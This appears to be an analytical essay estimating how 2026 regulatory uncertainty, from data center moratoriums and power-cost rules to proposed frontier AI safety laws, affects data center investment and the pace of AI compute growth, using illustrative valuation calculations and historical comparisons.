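A company that wants to build a data center usually needs approval from a town or county, a state agency, a utility and a grid operator, while a chip exporter needs it from one federal bureau. In 2026 many of the bodies that approve data centers changed their rules while developers were waiting for decisions.

### The rules that changed in 2026

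The most common local measure is a moratorium, a temporary stop on new permits while officials write permanent rules. Bommarito (2026), in *Moratorium Nation*, found at least 222 by April 2026, most of them on data centers and the rest on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, report that local governments passed 173 data center moratoriums in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025.

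Many of these measures are vague. Of the 348 moratorium texts that Bommarito analyzed across all these industries, 59% did not define what they banned and 77% had no exemptions. Some may also be illegal. Bommarito finds that Virginia and Pennsylvania do not let local governments impose moratoriums. Loudoun County, Virginia, had accepted this and instead required special approval for each data center. In September 2026 its board voted to pause new applications anyway, the trade publication DCD (2026) reported. Developers there do not know what the permanent rules will be or whether a court will strike down the pause.

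On July 14, New York imposed the first statewide pause on permits for large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits to data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, but exempts applications the agency had already declared complete. The pause lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects. Quartz (2026) reported that the study would take no more than a year, but the order sets no fixed deadline, according to the law firm Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The legislature has also passed a bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts, which could cover projects that developers shrink to just under 50 megawatts to avoid the order. Hochul had not signed the bill by August.

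Pennsylvania set conditions on data center development instead of pausing it. Developers must pay for their own energy infrastructure, meet binding environmental standards and obtain the local government's consent before they can get state permits, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). The consent requirement means that towns that cannot legally impose a moratorium can now block individual projects.

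In July, *Slowing Data Center Construction Signals the Need for Pro-Growth Reforms* (Dorsey and Wagoner, 2026) named Texas and Florida as states with more predictable rules. Two weeks later, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of large power users and a temporary halt to new data center grid connections (Gaus, 2026, *Data Center Backlash Comes to Texas*). Texas had 474 gigawatts of pending connection requests, compared with a record demand of about 85 gigawatts. Developers will never build most of these projects, but officials could not easily tell which requests were serious.

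### Who pays for the electricity

Data centers can raise other customers' bills before they open. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states including Virginia, holds auctions to secure power plants up to three years ahead, based on forecasts of demand. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) describes an estimate by PJM's independent market monitor that one $16.4 billion auction would have cost $6.5 billion less without data centers. About $6.2 billion of that difference came from data centers that were not yet running. Some of them may never open, because duplicate requests can inflate the forecasts.

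Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey passed laws to protect electricity customers other than data centers. *'Capital alone no longer clears a site'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Virginia's regulator told the utility Dominion Energy in July to make large customers contribute to the lines and substations it builds for them. Technology companies had signed a White House pledge in March to pay the full cost of the infrastructure they need. Sofi argues that no single authority can settle the matter, since federal regulators and grid operators govern the wholesale market while states largely control retail prices. In Congress, the Ratepayer Protection Act had cleared a committee by August.

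Tax breaks are also in doubt. Of the 38 states that offer them to data centers, 28 were considering whether to end or reduce them, according to the law firm Troutman's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026). One Virginia bill would end the state's sales tax exemption for data center equipment on January 1, 2027, eight years early. At a 6% tax rate, the owner of a $10 billion campus would pay about $350 million on its $5.8 billion of servers, and would pay again whenever it replaced them. The effect on construction would come mostly from the higher cost, rather than from uncertainty about it.

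### Where a developer can still walk away

At Bernstein's prices, the $10 billion campus would use about 290 megawatts, well above New York's threshold. Its developer first buys an option to purchase land at a fixed price, then applies for zoning approval and permits, pays for a grid study and signs a power contract. Lenders usually commit the main loan after that, and construction follows. The sums in this table are illustrative and assume that a site with power or an empty building would resell for half its cost.

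| Step completed | Unsettled rule that matters most | Spent so far | Lost by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land option | Moratorium or rezoning | $10 million | $10 million |
| Permits and grid study | State permits, grid audits | $40 million | $40 million |
| Land purchase and power contract | Who pays for lines and substations | $400 million | $200 million |
| Building | Power charges | $4.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
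| Servers | Tax breaks | $10 billion | $2.1 billion, plus any fall in server prices |

Until the developer signs the power contract, it can abandon the project and lose less than 1% of its cost. An unsettled rule therefore gives the developer little reason to delay the steps before signing, as with the campus built in stages. A one-year moratorium may not delay the opening if the site would have spent that year waiting for a grid connection.

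Oldham County, Kentucky, drafted a moratorium that exempted applications already filed, but it removed the exemption before passing the measure, and a developer that had applied to build a 100-megawatt data center gave up the project. The developer probably lost much less than it would have by stopping during construction. In many places the law also protects owners who have obtained permits and begun work, and Bommarito warns local governments that ignoring those rights could expose them to claims for compensation.

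Rules that make developers pay earlier increase what they lose if they cancel a project. A Texas law requires at least $100,000 for a grid study, which hardly matters to a serious builder but discourages speculative requests. Virginia's order could matter more, because a developer that pays for a substation cannot move it to another site. The order makes the cost of power more predictable, but a developer may want more certainty about its other permits before it signs.

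Lenders bear the same risks without sharing the gains. Lichtenberg reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley says developers must treat local opposition as a risk to be "underwritten like land, power, or labor". Troutman advises clients to consider how the threat of a halt could change their loan terms, and who will pay for idle workers and stored equipment. Neither gives a figure for how much more borrowers now pay.

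Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in New Mexico, shows how committing to a project before the approvals arrive can lead to delays. The SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) traces the delays through official filings. The project planned two gas power plants, each expected to emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that would trigger a stricter permit. State officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April Oracle, the campus's main customer, switched to cleaner fuel cells, but these still needed a new gas pipeline. The state had refused the pipeline a route across its land in March, and federal regulators opened a full review in May. Oracle told investors in June that it expected delivery in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first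 power in 2029.

The pollution limit in this case was long settled, but it was uncertain how officials would apply it and whether they would approve the pipeline's route. Local opponents slowed each step, and regulators received about 7,155 comments on the power plants. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that opposition rarely stops a well-funded project of this size, but can delay it by enough months that it misses important deadlines.

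### What the cancellation counts measure

Three organizations produce most of the counts of projects that local opposition has stopped. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a consulting firm that advises clients on political risk to data centers, so it benefits from concern about that risk. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the data service Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports that Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 projects stopped in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier.

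| Period | Who counted | Projects | Size | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to early 2025 | Data Center Watch | Not given | $64 billion | Blocked ($18 billion) or delayed ($46 billion) |
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts | Canceled |
| First quarter of 2026 | Data Center Watch | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
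| Second quarter of 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the 2025 total from Fortune (2026), and the two later totals from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

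In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* reported, without naming a source, that local opposition had "accompanied" at least $260 billion of canceled investment that year. Data Center Watch's totals for the first half of the year add up to $198 billion, so $260 billion could be a running total by autumn, but it would then include delays. The figure could also cover more than one year. Relae estimates that developers have withdrawn or stalled $271 billion of projects since 2024. (Johnson's article prints this as $271 million, but the third quarter of 2026 alone came to $64 billion.) Either way, the $260 billion probably does not consist only of projects canceled in 2026.

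Delayed projects can make up most of such a total. In Data Center Watch's first report, blocked projects accounted for only 28% of the $64 billion. At the same share, blocked projects would account for about $73 billion of the $260 billion, though the share may have changed since.

It is often unclear whether local opposition caused a cancellation. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of Relae's 16 projects and used zoning bans to stop four more, while developers withdrew the other five. A developer might also withdraw because it could not find a customer or a power supply, and could then blame local protests. Knuhtsen and colleagues find that most canceled projects were at an early stage, without equipment orders or a grid agreement.

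The number of blocked projects can also rise even when developers build everything they wanted. A developer that needs one $10 billion campus might apply at four sites. If each site has a 50% chance of approval and the decisions are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one is approved. On average, two applications would fail, and a tracker would record $20 billion of blocked investment. Taking all four sites through the permit stage would cost $160 million in the illustrative table, or 1.6% of the campus's cost. The strategy works less well if neighboring counties copy each other's bans, and at least 24 local governments in Georgia had paused data centers by April 2026.

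Some projects move after local opposition, and others go ahead in the same place. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* says that one developer moved a project across the state line after opposition in Memphis. The institute cites this to argue for a national ban, since a local ban can push a data center to a neighboring area. Fortune reported that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion project and that construction began weeks later.

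Local bans and electricity rules may affect where data centers are built more than how many are built. In the first half of 2026, Atlanta overtook northern Virginia in data center construction, according to figures from the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). This happened despite Georgia's many local pauses, although most of the projects under construction probably had their permits before the pauses began. New York's order has delayed nearly one gigawatt, compared with the 50 gigawatts or more that SemiAnalysis thinks the country could add in 2027.

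### OpenAI's paused British project

OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a planned data center project in Britain, in early April 2026. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK, Citing Regulatory Uncertainty, The Investment Signal* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the company cited high energy costs, and Engadget gave "regulatory issues" as another reason. OpenAI reportedly said it would go ahead once energy and regulatory conditions supported long-term investment.

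High energy costs could explain the pause even if the rules were certain. If electricity cost 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour in Britain than in the United States, a one-gigawatt site running all year would pay about $0.9 billion more, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost of such a site. A company could calculate this difference in advance and choose to build elsewhere.

Tech Jacks Solutions interprets the Stargate UK pause as a sign that British regulation was too unpredictable. But "regulatory issues" could equally mean rules that were clear but expensive to follow, and the reports it cites do not identify a specific rule. Pausing the project instead of canceling it fits the theory of waiting, because it keeps the option to build open, but it would also be a sensible way to press the government for cheaper power. Stargate UK is therefore weak evidence that regulatory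 uncertainty slows construction, and it should not count as a cancellation.

### Campuses for 2027 and campuses for 2028

EconoTimes reports that most projects planned for 2027 are already progressing, and that those planned for 2028 or later are more exposed to regulation. SemiAnalysis finds construction at an advanced stage on nearly half of the capacity that could open in 2027. The theory predicts a difference of this kind. Suppose the company has finished the building for its $10 billion campus and still has to buy $5.8 billion of servers. The campus will be worth $16 billion under a lenient rule or $8 billion under a strict one, with even odds:

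Finish now: 0.5 × (16 − 5.8) + 0.5 × (8 − 5.8) = $6.2 billion

Wait a year: 6.2 / 1.10 = $5.6 billion

The company finishes now because the campus is worth completing under either rule. A company that has not started still has $10 billion to commit, so it waits, as in the original example, unless a year's delay would reduce the campus's value by more than a tenth.

The calculation applies to rules that affect both old and new campuses, such as higher power charges. A moratorium that exempts projects with permits instead gives developers a reason to get permits sooner. A federal tax break adds to the pressure to build soon. Dorsey and Wagoner note that companies can deduct the full cost of a data center building immediately only if they start construction before 2029 and open it by 2031.

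Uncertainty should therefore most affect campuses due in 2028 and 2029. The largest sites take under two years to build, so most owners of these campuses will have to decide during 2027 and 2028 whether to start construction. A campus due in the 2030s needs only land and permits for now, which cost little to abandon. Forecasts for 2026 can't test this. Knuhtsen and colleagues changed their year-end estimate of the capacity hyperscalers were building for themselves in North America by only about 1% in six months, but companies had committed to nearly all of it before most of the moratoriums passed.

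The November elections made stricter rules more likely. Of the 55 local data center measures that passed, across 13 states, 52 favored limits on development, according to Owens (2026), *Data center development in flux after midterm election results*. That count leaves out measures that voters rejected. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to DCD's *NBC exit poll*. Investors had expected much of the opposition to fade after the elections, according to Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks*. If companies now simply expect stricter rules, any fall in building would come mainly from the expected strictness of the rules, not from uncertainty about them.

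Some leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium after the election, according to the planning news site Planetizen. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill in March that would stop construction and upgrades at data centers of 20 megawatts or more until Congress put safeguards in place. Morgan Stanley said in August that it did not expect a nationwide halt. If one passed, it would apply even to half-built campuses, and developers could not avoid it by moving to another state.

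## Safety rules for advanced AI

A moratorium stops a data center directly, while a safety law would affect it indirectly by limiting which models the AI developers renting its chips may train or sell. The owner's loss would depend on how much income comes from the restricted work and on what else the chips could be used for.

Suppose the $10 billion campus is worth $12 billion. Training the next generation of models brings in 30% of the campus's income, and running the newest models for customers brings in 40%. If a rule leaves chips idle, the owner can rent them out for other work at half price. These shares are invented to illustrate how widely the effect of a safety rule can vary.

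| Safety rule | Income lost | Campus then worth |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish safety plans and report incidents | 0.2% | $11.98 billion |
| Each year's new model reaches customers 90 days late | 0.4 × 0.5 × ¼ = 5% | $11.4 billion |
| No training of stronger models | 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% | $10.2 billion |

The reporting figure assumes that a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing and cuts that spending by the $20 million that compliance costs. A training ban would probably do more damage than the table shows, because many owners would have idle chips at the same time. If that pushed all rents down by a fifth, the campus would be worth about $8.2 billion, less than it cost.

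The threat of a ban that would cover chips already in place should make builders wait, because building early would not protect them. But developers might hurry their next training run if they expect a law to spare existing models. That rush would raise demand for compute for a while.

### Laws in force and laws proposed

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
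| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety plans, report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | Much the same |
| EU AI Act, largest models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, report incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Originally due August 2026; Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 | Rules for AI in areas such as hiring and credit |
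| House draft bill | Released June 2026, not passed | Audits twice a year, three-year freeze on some state laws |
| Senate draft bill | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Duty of care, federal power to block unsafe models |
| Dario Amodei's proposals | Published November 30, 2026 | Tests, outside evaluators, limits on pace |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | Filed November 12, 2026 | Would stop work on the most advanced models |

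The American laws already enacted would barely affect a data center's income. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, so ten maximum fines would equal 0.1% of the price of one campus. Such laws generally apply only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, although an essay in Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether this threshold spares them higher compliance costs.

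The EU can impose much larger penalties. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may fine the developer of a large general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which is $12 billion for a company with revenue of $400 billion. Developers are less certain about what would lead to a fine. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that neither the Commission's guidelines nor its code of practice is binding, although together they are the best interpretation available short of a court ruling. Under the proposed delay, some rules for high-risk uses would apply as late as December 2027. The delay matters little for compute, because those rules mainly concern particular uses of AI, not the training of large models.

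In the United States, it is also unsettled whether the federal government or the states will make the rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

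Congress has not settled the matter either. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The Senate draft would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that this could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws.

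Companies can already guess much of what a mild federal law would contain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same measures recurring in state and foreign rules, including safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment. The uncertainty that matters for a data center campus is whether a government will gain the power to stop a model's training or release, and how often it would use that power.

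Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a law that goes further than disclosure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The developer could still sell the new model in the meantime, so most of the campus's chips would stay in use.

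Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh. A six-week gap in training would cost the campus in the example about 1.7% of a year's income.

The definition of an unsafe model is also unsettled. A confidential Anthropic draft, which Politico obtained in October, would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Even with these thresholds, a developer planning a training run would have to guess whether officials will think an unfinished model poses such a threat.

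### How likely would a halt have to be?

The strictest outcome could come from a court. In the November lawsuit, Public Citizen and other nonprofits accuse OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division of unfair business practices under California law, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* by Claims Journal (2026).

Suppose the campus is worth $12 billion unless a court or Congress halts frontier development within a year, which would leave it worth $8 billion. If p is the chance of a halt, and a year's delay costs the first year's income but leaves the campus otherwise as valuable, the choices in billions of dollars are:

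Build now: 2 − 4p

Wait a year: (1 − p) × 2 / 1.10

Waiting is better once the probability of a halt, p, exceeds about 8%. If opening late also makes the campus worth 10% less, the threshold rises to about 39%. A hyperscaler that loses a lot by waiting can therefore ignore a halt it considers possible but unlikely, while a chipmaker that loses less may not be able to.

A federal halt looks unlikely soon. Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Democrats could push a bill through Congress but might face resistance from the White House, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump can veto bills until January 2029. A campus started in 2027 would open at about that time and earn most of its income afterwards, so the 2028 election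 may matter more to its owner than the current Congress. By Bernanke's reasoning, a company has little reason to wait now for an answer that far away.

### What investors did in September

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in developing more capable models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and other industry leaders quickly agreed. *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (郑, 2026) reports that the following Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 3.4%, losing $176.6 billion of market value, and AMD's fell 4.4%. *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元* (樊, 2026) puts the loss across chip and AI hardware companies worldwide at more than $500 billion.

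Shares of the companies that buy the chips did better. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that on Monday morning Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, while Amazon was down 1.6%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, hyperscalers would stop building data centers and "just digest what they have". Their profits could keep growing while their spending fell.

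A limit on hyperscalers' choices could make them more valuable because they compete, and each may build more than it would if its rivals held back. A slowdown that binds all of them would end that race, and investors may have welcomed it.

Other analysts doubted that spending would fall at all. Dan Ives argued that rivals would use a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. A strategist at Tiger Brokers told 樊 that demand for AI would depend more on how heavily customers use models than on how often developers train new ones.

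The share prices are weak evidence about the effect of safety rules, because the fall may have had other causes. On Monday, September 14, oil passed $108 a barrel and the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%. Nvidia's shares fell 8.3% in the five trading days that ended that day, but about 5 percentage points of the loss came before Monday. The fall was also modest by the standards of the year. In early July the main index of chip shares lost 12% in two days as investors moved into software (Constantin, 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*). In late August, a strong sales forecast added $441.5 billion to Nvidia's value in one day, 2.5 times what it lost on September 14.

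If investors thought a real slowdown would halve Nvidia's value, a 3.4% fall means they raised the probability of a slowdown by about 7 percentage points. If they thought it would cost Nvidia a quarter of its value, the rise was about 13 points. Either rise would be large for one weekend, but both estimates assume that nothing else moved the price.

Share prices also mostly reflect how strict investors expect the rules to be on average. More uncertainty around the same average would lower share prices much less, though it could still delay a data center campus.

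Chip shares were still up 50% for the year at the end of October, according to MarketWatch's *Chip stocks are suffering from a 'crisis of confidence'* (2026), but capital budgets are better evidence. Six weeks after the call for a slowdown, the four largest hyperscalers' combined spending plans for 2026 were still well above their January plans. But companies had committed most of their 2026 spending before September, so budgets for 2027 and 2028 will be a better test.

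Risk disclosures in company filings can add little evidence, because companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of and seldom say how much any one of them will reduce what they build. Loan terms would be more useful. If lenders feared a safety law, loans for a data center rented to one AI developer should have become more expensive after September, compared with loans backed by a hyperscaler with many other uses for the chips. Falling chip rents could produce the same gap, so the comparison would have to end before the market weakened in November.

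### Medical devices without a written standard

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk medical devices, such as heart valves, before companies can sell them. The first device of its kind often reaches the FDA before the agency has published a standard for judging that kind of device. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that these first devices spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in approval than the devices that followed them, and estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market.

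Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, and that they fell substantially once the agency published objective guidelines. Small companies were also less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that they find it harder to pay for a long, unpredictable review.

If a licensing law delayed each new AI model by an extra 7.2 months, the campus in the example would lose about 12% of its income, or $1.4 billion of its value. A real law would probably cause a smaller loss. AI developers release new models much more often than companies invent new kinds of device, so regulators would have more chances to learn what to ask for. Stern also measured approval times and which companies entered a market, rather than spending on buildings and equipment. And a device maker can't sell a new product until the FDA approves it, whereas a data center can run older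 models while a new one awaits approval.

### Reactors redesigned during construction

American nuclear plants show what happens when safety rules change after construction starts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its requirements after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and again after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Utilities had to change the designs of partly built plants and sometimes tore out finished work.

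The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) found that 75 plants on which construction began between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times as much as their owners had first estimated. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that the 51 reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished earlier and took 2.2 times as long to build.

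Changing rules explain only part of this. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. Growth in electricity demand also slowed in the 1970s, and utilities were canceling orders before the accident.

AI safety laws mostly regulate models, so a new one would rarely force an owner to rebuild a data center. The exception would be a law that set physical security standards for sites that hold powerful models. Data centers also take less time to build than some other large projects, which leaves less time for rules to change during construction. If rules change at random, once every five years on average, a project that takes two years to build has a 33% chance of facing a change before it is finished, compared with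 86% for one that takes ten.

The commission later limited its own power to change the rules for existing plants. Since 1985 it has generally had to show that a new requirement would make a plant substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the cost. A similar limit in an AI law would protect developers from some of the worst outcomes, but it would also make it harder for officials to respond to unforeseen dangers.

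### Do clear rules attract investment?

Supporters of early regulation argue that companies invest more when they know what the law requires. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a Bank for International Settlements paper on regulatory sandboxes, programs in which financial startups test products under a regulator's supervision. Companies that entered one raised about 15% more funding. Abiri also cites an 80% rise in European AI investment as evidence that regulation does not drive money away.

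Neither figure isolates the effect of clear rules. Startups in a sandbox get a regulator's help and attention, which may reassure investors whatever the rules are. Regulators also choose which companies to admit. AI investment was rising in many countries, so Europe's growth could have come despite its regulation. Stern's finding on published guidelines supports the argument better because it is about clarity itself.

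The case against early rules is that they may not stay clear. Leicht's *A Moving Target* points out that the EU AI Act first focused on particular uses of AI, then added rules for general-purpose models, and needed further adjustment when developers began to rely more on computing done after training. Leicht also sees problems with laws that take effect only when AI reaches a certain ability. If an expert panel decides when that has happened, companies face "untenable regulatory uncertainty", and if a test decides, developers can train a model to score well or badly on it. Leicht still supports transparency rules, which work for any kind of AI, and AEI also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, so the disagreement is mainly about stricter laws.

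In the campus example, even a clear rule can delay construction if it is likely enough to change. Suppose the government adopts the middle version of the rule, which makes the campus worth $12 billion, but there is a probability q that it will replace it within a year with the lenient or the strict version, with even odds. Building now still gains $2 billion on average. Waiting gains $2 billion if the rule survives and $3 billion on average if it does not, so waiting is worth (2 + q) / 1.10 billion dollars today. The company therefore waits if q exceeds 20%.

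If a year's delay also makes the campus worth 10% less, waiting is never better than building now, however likely the government is to reopen the rule. A lasting rule would therefore speed up the construction of chip factories more than that of data centers.

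## How much slower the buildout is because of uncertainty

Counting every campus that an unsettled rule delays would overstate the slowdown in AI compute, because when one company holds back while chips, memory and power equipment are scarce, another will usually buy them instead. Estimating the slowdown therefore requires knowing how much spending each rule could affect, how much of it companies hold back because the rule is unsettled, and how much of that other buyers replace.

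### When another buyer takes the supply

Suppose memory makers can supply chips for 100 campuses this year and companies want to build 120. Memory is then the binding constraint, meaning its supply sets the total. If an unsettled rule deters ten of the campuses, companies still want to build 110, and 100 get built. The total falls only if the rule deters more than 20. If companies had wanted only 95 campuses, each one the rule deterred would have reduced the total by one.

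Something like the first case happened in 2025. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Chinese customers bought a lot of it until American export controls cut off those sales around the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million units to China in December 2024 alone. By the second half of 2025, four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) were using nearly all the world's supply.

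Such replacement works best for equipment that can be used anywhere. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that several makers of electrical equipment have sold their main products three to four years ahead, so a canceled order passes to the next buyer in line. But a grid connection is only useful to someone who wants to build nearby.

Replacement also weakens over time, because suppliers expand less when fewer buyers compete. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, including the ASML machines. Companies waiting for a rule are less likely to make such offers.

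### What limited building in 2026

A memory shortage limited the supply of chips for most of the year. Epoch AI found that all three memory suppliers had effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. In 2025 the four chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to processors, but only about 12% of advanced processor output, according to Epoch AI. They could get more processors by outbidding phone and PC makers, but they had few other buyers to outbid for memory.

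The shortage also makes spending plans a poor guide to how much companies are building. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that higher prices for memory and other components added $20 billion to Amazon's 2026 budget, which equals the budget's entire increase from $200 billion to $220 billion.

Power was the tighter limit in many places. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait for a grid connection at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that new gas turbines take five to seven years to arrive. The grid operator PJM raised its forecast of demand for 2028–29 by about 2 gigawatts, but its July 2026 auction attracted only about 0.5 gigawatts of new supply for that year.

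Crosier and colleagues model an investor who decides how fast to build power plants without knowing how many data centers will open. Each new plant lowers the price the investor's other plants earn, so the investor may stop building while demand is still growing. If unsettled rules make data center demand harder to predict, they could slow the building of power plants too, and no other buyer would make up for that.

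Money was a weaker limit, at least for the largest companies. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier AI compute. But their spare cash is shrinking. Chittum reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

### How much capacity is late, and why

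In March 2026, the energy data firm Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30–50% of the at least 16 gigawatts of data center capacity planned worldwide for 2026 would not open that year. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that about 5 gigawatts were under construction and up to 11 showed no sign of construction. In July, the firm Currence gave the same 30–50% range, according to Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026). But Currence's totals match Sightline's, down to the 777 sites, so its report is not independent confirmation.

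Knuhtsen and colleagues, whose firm sells competing data, think these figures mostly measure unrealistic announcements. They say the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States. One company announced a 400-megawatt campus in Texas that would begin opening within a year, while the company was still looking for a developer and customers. Wood Mackenzie's figures fit this criticism, since newer developers, many of them speculative, hold 39% of planned US capacity, according to T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth*.

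None of these firms gives the share of late capacity that each cause explains. Latitude Media (2026) lists power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition as Sightline's causes, without dividing the total among them. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe three real delays in detail:

| Site | Delay | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | First building took 10–11 months instead of four | Late suppliers, slow installation of cooling |
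| Core Scientific, Texas | Missed its 2025 target | Permits, redesign for new Nvidia servers, weather |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | First power in 2029 instead of 2026 | Permits, gas pipeline, local opposition |

Of three delays that a firm picked as examples, regulation was the main cause of one and a partial cause of another. Three examples chosen this way can't give a reliable estimate of the share of delays that regulation causes.

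The firm's forecasts for the end of 2026 put a rough upper limit on how much regulatory uncertainty has delayed the buildout in the near term. Over six months, its estimate of capacity at hyperscalers' own North American sites barely changed, and its estimate for sites that other companies build and lease out changed by less than 5%. New delays from all causes could therefore have removed only a few percent of that capacity, and regulatory uncertainty can explain only part of that loss. The limit doesn't apply to campuses planned for 2028, which companies had not yet committed to.

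### Turning a shortfall into time

AI compute is growing so fast that even a large percentage shortfall amounts to a short delay. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which means that it doubles about every nine months. If companies buy a share s fewer chips every quarter than they otherwise would, the buildout runs behind by

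9 × log₂(1 / (1 − s)) months

For a 5% shortfall this gives 0.67 months, or about three weeks.

| Fewer chips sold each quarter | Time behind |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days |
| 2% | 8 days |
| 5% | 20 days |
| 10% | 6 weeks |
| 20% | 3 months |

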